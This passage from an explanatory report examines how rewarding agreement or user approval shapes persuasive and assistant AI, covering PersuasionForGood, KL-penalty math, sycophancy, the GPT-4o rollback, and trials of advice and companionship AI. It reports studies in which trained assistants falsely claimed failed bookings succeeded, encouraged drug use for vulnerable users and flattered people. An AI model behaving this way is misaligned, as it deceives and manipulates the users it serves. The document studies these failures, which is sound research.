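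Which method is most persuasive at first can depend on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Joshua Kalla had followed people for months in the deep-canvassing experiments, but here the researchers measured attitudes immediately after the chat, so the results can't show whether a strategy's persistence also varies between models.

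These studies mostly compared ways of presenting an argument. None randomly assigned a chatbot to use guilt, repeated requests or a low-ball offer, then compared the results immediately and weeks later, so they can't show how long agreement lasts when a chatbot wins it by wearing someone down, as one did with Anna.

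## What a reward for agreement selects for in agents trained to persuade

Many researchers who train persuasive agents use PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 text conversations about giving money to charity. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired online workers and randomly chose one of each pair to persuade the other to donate some of their pay to Save the Children. When the chat ended, both typed the amount they wanted to give into a private text box.

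The researchers annotated 300 of the conversations by hand. In these, 236 people agreed to donate, but 88 of them then gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. Seven gave more. (The paper puts the first two groups at 43% and 11%, but 88 and 22 are 37% and 9% of 236.)

These people hadn't had time to forget, since they typed the amount straight after the chat. Kelman's account of compliance fits better, because the persuader could see the promise but not the donation. The instructions may also have produced some empty promises. They encouraged workers to keep talking until they reached an agreement, so a worker who wanted to finish had a reason to say yes, as Anna did.

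A reward of one point per agreement would have given 236 points for 148 donors. Such a reward can still be a good guide to which tactics work. If people break the same share of their promises whatever the persuader says, the tactic that wins the most promises also wins the most donors. The reward becomes misleading when tactics that win more agreement lead fewer people to act on it.

### How training changes the mix of tactics

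Suppose an agent uses one tactic per conversation. It picks tactic *i* with probability qᵢ before training and pᵢ afterwards, and the tactic earns an average reward of rᵢ.

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to stop the agent drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The standard penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the old and new probabilities move apart. Training then looks for the probabilities that maximise

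Σ pᵢ rᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The first sum is the average reward, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one tactic to another can't improve the total, so rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) must be the same for every tactic. Rearranging gives

pᵢ = qᵢ × exp(rᵢ / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each tactic's new weight is therefore proportional to its starting weight times exp(rᵢ / β). With β at 0.1, a tactic that earns 0.1 more reward than another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. Halving β raises the factor to about 7.4.

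Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out what happens to behaviour that a developer didn't intend to reward. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) They studied agents that endorse users' false beliefs, but the argument applies to any outcome, including what users do a month later.

Let yᵢ be the average delayed outcome of tactic *i*, and Y = Σ pᵢ yᵢ the average over all conversations. As the training pressure 1/β rises, each pᵢ changes at a rate of pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the current average reward. Tactics with above-average rewards become more common and the others become rarer. Multiplying each change by yᵢ and adding them up gives

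dY / d(1/β) = Σ pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) yᵢ = Cov(r, y)

This is the covariance between the reward and the delayed outcome. It is positive if tactics with higher rewards tend to have better delayed outcomes. If they tend to have worse ones, the covariance is negative and more pressure makes the delayed outcome worse.

The same calculation for the reward gives the reward's variance, which can't be negative. So in this idealised model, the score the developer sees rises or holds steady whether the delayed outcome is improving or getting worse.

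The covariance depends on how often the agent currently uses each tactic, so its sign can change during training. Under the formula, a tactic that the starting model never uses stays unused, because the formula only multiplies existing weights. Real training algorithms only approximate the formula, but Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, a simpler method that leaves the model unchanged and has the agent draft N replies and send the one that scores highest.

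### An invented example

Suppose a stop-smoking agent starts by using three tactics equally often. The numbers below are made up to show the mechanism.

| Tactic | Users who agree to quit | Agreements that last | Lasting agreement among all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press for an answer | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| Give arguments | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Draw out the user's own reasons | 40% | 80% | 32% |

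On average, 50% of users agree and 26% reach a lasting agreement. The next table shows what happens when training rewards agreement or lasting agreement.

| Training | Press / argue / draw out | Agreement | Lasting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% / 33% / 33% | 50.0% | 26.0% |
| Reward agreement, β = 0.2 | 51% / 31% / 19% | 53.2% | 24.3% |
| Reward agreement, β = 0.1 | 67% / 24% / 9% | 55.8% | 23.0% |
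| Reward agreement, β = 0.05 | 87% / 12% / 2% | 58.5% | 21.6% |
| Reward lasting agreement, β = 0.1 | 18% / 27% / 55% | 46.4% | 28.1% |

For every 1,000 users, an agent rewarded for agreement at β = 0.1 gets 58 more agreements than an untrained agent but 30 fewer lasting ones. A developer who compared the two on agreement alone would release the trained agent. An agent rewarded for lasting agreement gets 21 more lasting agreements than the untrained one but would look worse on agreement at the end of the chat.

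The covariance at the start is −0.0037. Multiplying it by the pressure, 10, predicts a fall of 3.7 percentage points in lasting agreement. The actual fall is 3.0 points, because the covariance shrinks as the agent settles on one tactic and its behavior varies less.

### When rewarding agreement does no harm

Rewarding agreement can increase lasting agreement even if the tactics that win more agreement also produce less durable agreements. Suppose instead that 60% of agreements won by pressing for an answer lasted, along with 65% of those won by arguments and 70% of those won by drawing out reasons. Agreements won by pressing would still be the least likely to last, but pressing would leave 36% of all users with a lasting agreement, compared with 32.5% for arguments and 28% for drawing out reasons. Rewarding agreement at β = 0.1 would then raise lasting agreement from 32.2% to 34.4%.

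A reward for agreement also doesn't conflict with durable persuasion if agreements last equally well whichever tactic produced them. Agreements won with the door-in-the-face technique may last nearly as well as others, so an agent that learned it from such a reward could bring in more people who actually donate, even if one objects to the method.

When tactics earn the same reward but have different later effects, as Freedman's two threats would have, training leaves their relative frequency unchanged instead of favouring the better one.

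For a one-off act, the simplest solution is often to reward the act instead of the promise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. Those who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than those who had talked to one of 18 professional canvassers. An agent rewarded based on that money would earn nothing for empty promises. This kind of reward wouldn't help an agent trying to get someone to stop smoking, because the user can't do that before the chat closes.

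### Does the conflict arise in practice?

To find out, researchers would need to measure the immediate and later effects of many tactics and check whether they are correlated. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) makes a similar comparison between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. In its first study, talking to a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, both across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in that study and across eight persuasion strategies in another.

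If that result holds generally, training an agent to change attitudes would, on average, do little to help it choose methods that get signatures. It wouldn't reduce signatures either, as it would if the covariance were negative. But eight or 15 conditions are few for estimating a correlation, and random error in each estimate would make a real correlation look weaker. Signing a petition is also a single act, so the study provides little evidence about lasting effects.

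*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) used language models to label all 10,600 of the persuaders' messages in PersuasionForGood with strategies such as guilt, reciprocity and foot-in-the-door. Broad categories of strategy explained only about 1.5% of the variation in whether people donated.

Guilt stood out among the individual strategies. In the 104 conversations where the persuader used it, 32.7% of people donated, compared with 56.0% in the rest. This may be partly because persuaders turned to guilt once they sensed they were losing. Only 15.6% donated when guilt first appeared late in the conversation, compared with 45.9% when it appeared early.

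During the chat, people's replies to guilt-inducing messages were also almost neutral on average, while their replies to persuasion in general were fairly positive. A reward based on these replies might therefore discourage guilt too. Petrova and colleagues didn't test whether some strategies led to more broken promises than others, but researchers could check, because the 300 hand-annotated conversations record both promises and donations. Only 88 people promised and gave nothing, so researchers could probably detect only large differences.

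### Choosing the reply most likely to change someone's mind

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of a persuasion reward on real people, rewarding predicted belief change instead of agreement. They trained a version of GPT-4o as the reward model, using 56,283 conversations to teach it to predict at each turn how persuasive the conversation would be. Another model then drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest prediction. This method, called best-of-N, does not change the model that drafts the replies.

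The reward model made open-source Llama models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive on average. It raised the persuasive effect of the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate more than 9,000 highly persuasive conversations made no significant difference to persuasion.

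Models that companies had already trained extensively gained much less from the reward model, about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from. If so, the formula above also implies a smaller gain, because the reward's variance limits how much it can rise.

The reward model also led the Llama models to make 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and it lowered the share of claims that fact-checking rated as accurate by 2.22 percentage points. Training the models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not make them more persuasive.

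Larger losses of accuracy appeared elsewhere in the study. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

The evidence suggests that the models' inaccuracy was more a by-product of making many claims than the reason they persuaded people. Conversations with more factual claims were generally more persuasive, and models that made many claims tended to get more of them wrong. After controlling for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones didn't predict more persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. A developer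 might therefore be able to penalise false claims without giving up much persuasion.

It isn't known whether the reward model's extra persuasion lasts, because the one-month follow-up was part of the first experiment, whose conversations supplied the reward model's training data.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar problem when they changed the models themselves. Two open models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated audience members chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned to imitate the winners. The table shows results from a version of the training in which the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o judged whether messages were misleading.

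| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became less misleading. Qwen became more misleading about products while its sales barely improved. Rewarding popularity therefore doesn't reduce honesty by a fixed amount for each gain in sales, but it doesn't ensure that messages stay honest either.

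The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

### Learning from whole conversations

Reinforcement learning over whole conversations can teach an agent to plan ahead, which choosing the best reply at each turn doesn't do. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to train an agent on PersuasionForGood.

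A language model reviewed each finished conversation and generated something better the persuader could have said. Another model simulated the rest of the conversation from there, and a language model estimated the reward. The agent learned from both the original and the simulated conversations. In this method, "hindsight" means knowing how the conversation ended, and nobody looked at what donors thought or did later.

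The reward was the amount the user agreed to donate, up to $2. The method turns its estimates into a policy by multiplying the starting model's probabilities by an exponential of how much better than average each choice seems, much like the formula above. In a test with 15 people, the agent's average reward was 0.57, compared with 0.52 for the next best agent, a difference much smaller than the variation between conversations. With simulated users, the averages were 0.85 and 0.64.

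#### A penalty for changing one's mind

The reward that Zeng and colleagues used, with its penalty for changes of mind, weights its three parts like this:

reward = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

(The formula printed in the paper repeats the change-of-mind symbol where the agreement term should be, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

The penalty for a broken promise may be too small. If each term is either 0 or 1, the agent earns 0.8 when a user promises to donate and does so, and 0 when a user refuses and gives nothing. When a user promises and gives nothing, the agent earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is still more than it earns from an honest refusal. To reverse that, the penalty would have to be larger than the 0.4 for agreement.

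The data also count changes of mind in either direction, including when someone refuses during the chat but donates afterwards. A penalty based on that count would therefore punish the agent for a donation.

There is a more basic problem with the predictions. Three small models estimated the terms from the text of the conversation, and they explained very little of the variation in the real outcomes:

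| Term | Weight | R² (share of variation explained) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.4 | 0.015 |
| Donation | 0.4 | 0.155 |
| Change of mind | −0.2 | 0.063 |

The agreement predictor was not significantly better than chance, yet it had the same weight as the donation predictor. An agent trained on such estimates may learn to exploit their errors.

Zeng and colleagues report that the penalty reduced changes of mind and slightly increased donations. But the language model Mistral played the donors, and the results came from the same kind of weak predictors. Without a test on people, this shows that the agent learned to raise its predicted score, not that people kept more promises. Counting a broken promise against the agent is still a good idea, and PersuasionForGood has the real donations needed to test it more directly.

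#### Agreeing to evacuate

In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose between styles of persuasion, such as empathetic or directive, when talking to residents who don't want to leave during a wildfire. The reward is 1 if the resident agrees to evacuate and 0 otherwise. Their conference slides describe the goal as whether the resident "actually" evacuates, but the reward measures only agreement, and a resident who agrees but doesn't leave could die.

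People playing residents agreed to leave in 79% of conversations with this agent, compared with 74% for a language model given no examples. Since they were role-playing, nobody could check whether they left.

Human operators persuaded Ross, a resident stranded with passengers in wheelchairs, 93% of the time, often by offering to send a van, while the language models persuaded him 50% of the time. In one failed conversation, the model told Ross that rescue units were overwhelmed and that he must leave on his own.

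An agent trained on agreement is likely to learn to offer the van. If there is no van, the resident has agreed on false terms, as in a low-ball, and may be waiting at home for it. A reward for agreement would still score that conversation as a success.

#### Getting a decision without changing more minds

One of the newest systems helps to separate persuasion from closing the deal. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small language model to persuade a simulated person on matters such as health and money. The final reward depended mainly on that person's decision:

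| Decision | Points |
|---|---|
| Full acceptance | +3 |
| Acceptance if one outside detail checks out | +1 |
| No decision | −1 |
| Rejection | −3 |

After each message, the researchers also asked the simulated person three yes/no questions outside the conversation: whether the persuader understood their worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether they felt more open to the proposal. The agent earned extra reward when the answers became more favourable.

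With a moderate weight on these answers, the agent won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% when it learned from the final reward alone. With twice that weight, it did so in only 30.0%, but the simulated people ended up just as favourable on the three questions. The extra acceptances at the moderate weight therefore seem to have come from getting more people to decide, without making them more convinced on average.

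That isn't necessarily bad, since someone who is convinced may only need a clear next step. But an immediate yes earns the agent more points than any delay. It earns a third as many if the person wants to see a price in writing first, and loses a point if they want time to think. A person like Ben might reasonably want either.

Liu and colleagues built simulated people who resist pressure and repeated arguments, which gave their agent some incentive to avoid both. This discourages pressure only when it fails. They note that a question about feeling pressured could penalise manipulation directly, but they didn't include one in their experiments.

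### Practising on simulated people

Most of these agents learned from simulated people or imagined conversations, so the reward can also go wrong by favoring tactics that work on a language model, whether or not they work on people. Hong and colleagues found that many language models are too agreeable when they play users, so they trained their own simulator on real conversations and a tougher one on the least successful of those conversations.

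In Zhang and colleagues' first simulation, their agent came last, getting 63% of the simulated residents to agree to leave, while a language model given no examples got 81%. With human role-players, their agent did better than the language model, so a developer who chose between the two using the first simulation would have picked the worse one. When the researchers rewrote the simulated residents to include the kinds of resistance people had shown, their agent's success rate rose to 92%.

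*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* found that ordinary language models, when told to play the person being persuaded, don't reproduce how people's beliefs change during a conversation. It proposes a simulated person whose beliefs are tracked explicitly and updated after each message. This could make the reward at the end of the chat more realistic, but matching people's beliefs from one message to the next provides no data on what they believe a month later.

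## User approval as a reward: ratings in the moment and regret later

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude aren't usually told to win anyone over, but part of their training rewards replies that people like. Suppose a user describes shouting at her sister and asks whether she was right. One reply says that anyone would have been angry and she has nothing to apologise for. Another says that her anger makes sense, then asks how the argument might have looked to her sister. If she gives the first reply a thumbs-up and a developer trains on her rating, the assistant will give more replies like it, regardless of how the sisters are getting on a week later.

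Approval is a good guide when people can judge the result immediately, for example by running code. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that approval is a poor guide for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer people want to hear is often not the most helpful one. They want developers to offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being.

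### How ratings reward sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the evidence doesn't warrant it. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading assistants and looked for a cause in the data used for RLHF. People were more likely to prefer a reply that matched their own views. Both people and the reward models trained on their preferences sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

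This doesn't prove that ratings are the main cause. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models may also pick up sycophancy from their training text before anyone rates their replies. But the formula Shapira and colleagues used implies that if sycophantic replies tend to earn higher scores, training on those scores will make such replies more common.

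On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI initially thought each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. In another passage, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

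Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a main score and a predicted thumbs-up score:

| Reply | Main score | Thumbs-up score | Total, main score weighted 80% | Total, main score weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training starts to favour flattery once the weight on the main score drops below 60%, even though the two replies and their scores on both measures stay the same.

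OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that users had rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. Like the new reward, these tests relied on users' approval, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at winning it.

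In its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is the company's own diagnosis, and because OpenAI had made several changes at once, the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Williams and colleagues had tested this kind of reward more directly five months earlier. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Language models simulated users and rated its replies, and each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

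In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip. A real traveller might discover the lie at the airport, long after giving a good rating.

In other settings, the assistant learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted to hear that these were fine, and to agree with extreme political views. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this last setting was unrealistic, because the simulated users tried the harmful activity and enjoyed it before the conversation ended.

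Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users did so, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users' drug habits and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

Even so few users can have this effect if the agent can tell what kind of user it is talking to. The earlier formula for how rewards change its tactics then applies separately to each kind, using only the rewards those users give, and doesn't depend on how many of them there are. In practice, the agent has to meet enough of them to learn what they reward, but the rewards from the other 98% don't cancel theirs out.

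Harm to such a small group is also hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even if it gave harmful advice to every vulnerable user, 98 out of 100 randomly chosen conversations could look fine.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm, with mixed results. First, they added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's test scores. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them.

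The researchers designed the simulated users to give harmful replies high ratings. The experiments therefore show what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real people give them.

### What Claude users approved of

Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study of sycophancy, later led *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looked at real users' ratings. The researchers first analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. They were looking for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

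The researchers couldn't observe people's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates for severe cases:

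| What the conversation could distort | Typical example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that people are conspiring against the user | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | Claude calls the user's partner "toxic" and says to leave | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude writes intimate messages and the user sends them unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily of the first kind alone. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% showed it.

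The stop-smoking chatbot got Anna to agree by pressing her, but Claude seldom had to push anyone. Users typically asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?" and accepted the answer.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues turned to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole sample:

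| What the conversation contained | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgement | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had taken an action against their own values, such as sending a scripted message | Well below average |

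A developer who trained on these ratings could therefore reward conversations that some users would later regret. Some people who had sent messages Claude wrote came back and said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

However, the ratings in the sample are of different conversations, mostly by different people. Nobody asked the users who had clicked thumbs-up to rate the same conversation again a month later, so the sample doesn't show people changing their minds about a conversation.

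The low ratings are also partly a result of how the researchers identified these cases. They couldn't see what users did after closing the chat, so they inferred it from what users wrote, and expressions of regret were one of the signs they looked for. Someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Users who were happy with the message they sent, or who regretted it but never told Claude, would be missing from this group.

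The same problem affects the high ratings for false beliefs, since the signs of those beliefs included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". More worryingly, high ratings are likely anyway because people who still believe something false have no reason to regret the conversation that convinced them, so waiting longer before asking for a rating may not help. Most users in this group kept their false beliefs, even though some appeared to have lost money or ended relationships because of them.

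Users also choose whether to leave a rating, and they probably do so more often when a conversation is unusually good or bad. Potentially disempowering conversations received higher approval across all topics, so the difference doesn't simply reflect, say, people who ask for relationship advice rating more generously than programmers. But we don't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

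The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether that was because Claude had changed, because its users had, or because different people were leaving ratings.

### Does a reward model make the same mistake?

Developers can reward something other than raw thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

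The researchers wrote 3,600 conversations that might lead to a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then drafted 32 replies to each, and a grader labelled every draft as disempowering or not. For example, if a user asked Claude to make a moral judgement for them, giving a direct verdict would count as disempowering, but helping them work out their own values would not.

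The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which keeps the reward model's favourite of N drafts, to see which drafts it preferred. If it tended to prefer disempowering replies, they would become more common as N increased. For comparison, the researchers also used an artificial reward model that always chose a reply that wasn't disempowering if one was available. If half the drafts for a conversation are disempowering, the chance that eight random drafts all are is only 1 in 256, so this model could almost always avoid choosing one.

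The standard reward model barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, which means the covariance between its score and disempowerment was close to zero. Unlike users' ratings, its scores didn't favor disempowering replies, but it still failed to select many replies that would have avoided the problem.

The 360 conversations were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result is weak evidence of how often the reward model goes wrong in ordinary use. The grader also sometimes gave different labels to replies with no obvious difference, or treated identical advice differently because one reply added something like "but you know best".

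### Trials of flattery and advice

Randomised experiments can show whether flattering replies change people's behaviour, but users' ratings can't, because people who want flattery may differ from those who don't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how such affirmation affects people in a dispute.

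In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one less ready to take their side. After eight rounds of conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

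They still rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A reward based on any of these three answers would have favoured the sycophantic model.

It's harder to say how much harm the sycophantic model did. The experiment compared it with another model, so part of the difference may have come from that model talking people into apologising. Nobody independently judged who was in the wrong, and some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. Participants also reported only their intentions right after the chat, and might have apologised the next day anyway.

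Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to spend 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o either about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. Around 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same about the advice they had received, which makes the first figure less striking. More than 60% reported following advice even when it was hard to reverse or had serious consequences.

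Following the advice didn't seem to leave people better off. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because thinking about problems is unpleasant. Two to three weeks later, the groups no longer differed.

People who followed advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who didn't, but the gap was at least as large in the hobby group, so it isn't proof that the advice worked. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.

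The trial compared two kinds of conversation, so it can't show whether either was better than no conversation. It also covered only a single chat and relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice. Still, it shows why advice shouldn't be judged only by whether people follow it. A reward for getting people to follow advice would have favoured the conversations about problems, even though they did no more for well-being than conversations about hobbies.

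Sycophancy as a whole didn't predict whether people followed advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow it when the model had flattered them. This correlation doesn't show that flattery caused the difference, because people who invite flattery may also be more eager to take advice.

### A month with a friendlier AI

First impressions can also mislead when people keep using the same assistant. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, report a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", ranging from a warm model that joked and talked about its feelings to a cold, formal one.

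The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the colder ones. The first six rows are in points out of 100, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood right after talking to it, average over the month | +2.5 |
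| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Ratings from the first session would have greatly exaggerated people's long-term preference for the relationship-seeking AI. People gradually found it less engaging and came to like the colder versions more. The lift in mood also shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations, which developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will go on liking relationship-seeking behaviour.

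But people became more attached to the AI even as its appeal faded. Sadness at the end of conversations rose during the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues consider a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a colder one.

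This makes continued use a risky reward. It could favour the relationship-seeking AI for making people want to come back, even though their emotional and social health was no better than with the colder AI. The result for emotional health has a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial is unlikely to have missed a substantial average benefit or harm. It could still have missed serious effects on a small number of vulnerable people.

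The ratings of helpfulness are more encouraging. People didn't find the relationship-seeking AI more helpful than the colder one, and this changed little over the month. Asking whether a conversation was helpful, rather than engaging, might therefore avoid part of the problem without any follow-up. It wouldn't always work, since Cheng's participants thought the sycophantic replies were higher quality.

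A shorter trial also suggests that repeated use matters. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than whether it had personal information about them. But everyone used the AI for five days, so the trial randomised only whether the AI had that information.

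### An app that seemed to improve well-being

Some AI products may be both popular and good for people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, the wellness app that produced no manipulative farewells in the study of companion apps. They randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to either six weeks of access to the app or a waiting list. They asked the students with access to use it at least twice a week, and those students used it on about three and a half days a week on average.

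By the sixth week, these students reported more positive emotions than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness also fell more and their sense of belonging rose more. Their mindfulness held steady over the term, while it declined in the other group. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress, although the students hadn't been chosen for having these problems.

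Differences between Flourish and the AI in Kirk's trial could explain why Flourish had the better result. Its chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal, going for a walk or paying someone a compliment, and its designers wanted it to encourage contact with other people as well as use of the app. A user who follows these suggestions may benefit from a friendship or a new habit even when the app is closed.

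The comparison groups could also explain why the results differ. Kirk and Luettgau compared one AI conversation with another, while Cachia's control group had no app at all. Cachia's students knew whether they had received the app, and any activity that felt supportive might have raised their scores. If Kirk had compared a friendly AI with a waiting list, the AI might have looked beneficial too.

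There are other reasons for caution. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, Julian De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. Most of the significant differences in how the groups changed over time had p-values between .02 and .05, close to the usual cutoff, and the trial tested many outcomes. The students still had the app when they answered the last survey, so the trial can't show whether the benefits would have lasted without it.

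## Measuring attitudes and behaviour after the conversation

To find out whether an agent's tactics have lasting effects, researchers have to go back to the people it talked to. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the stop-smoking chatbot should press users for an answer or draw out their own reasons for quitting. A suitable experiment would run like this:

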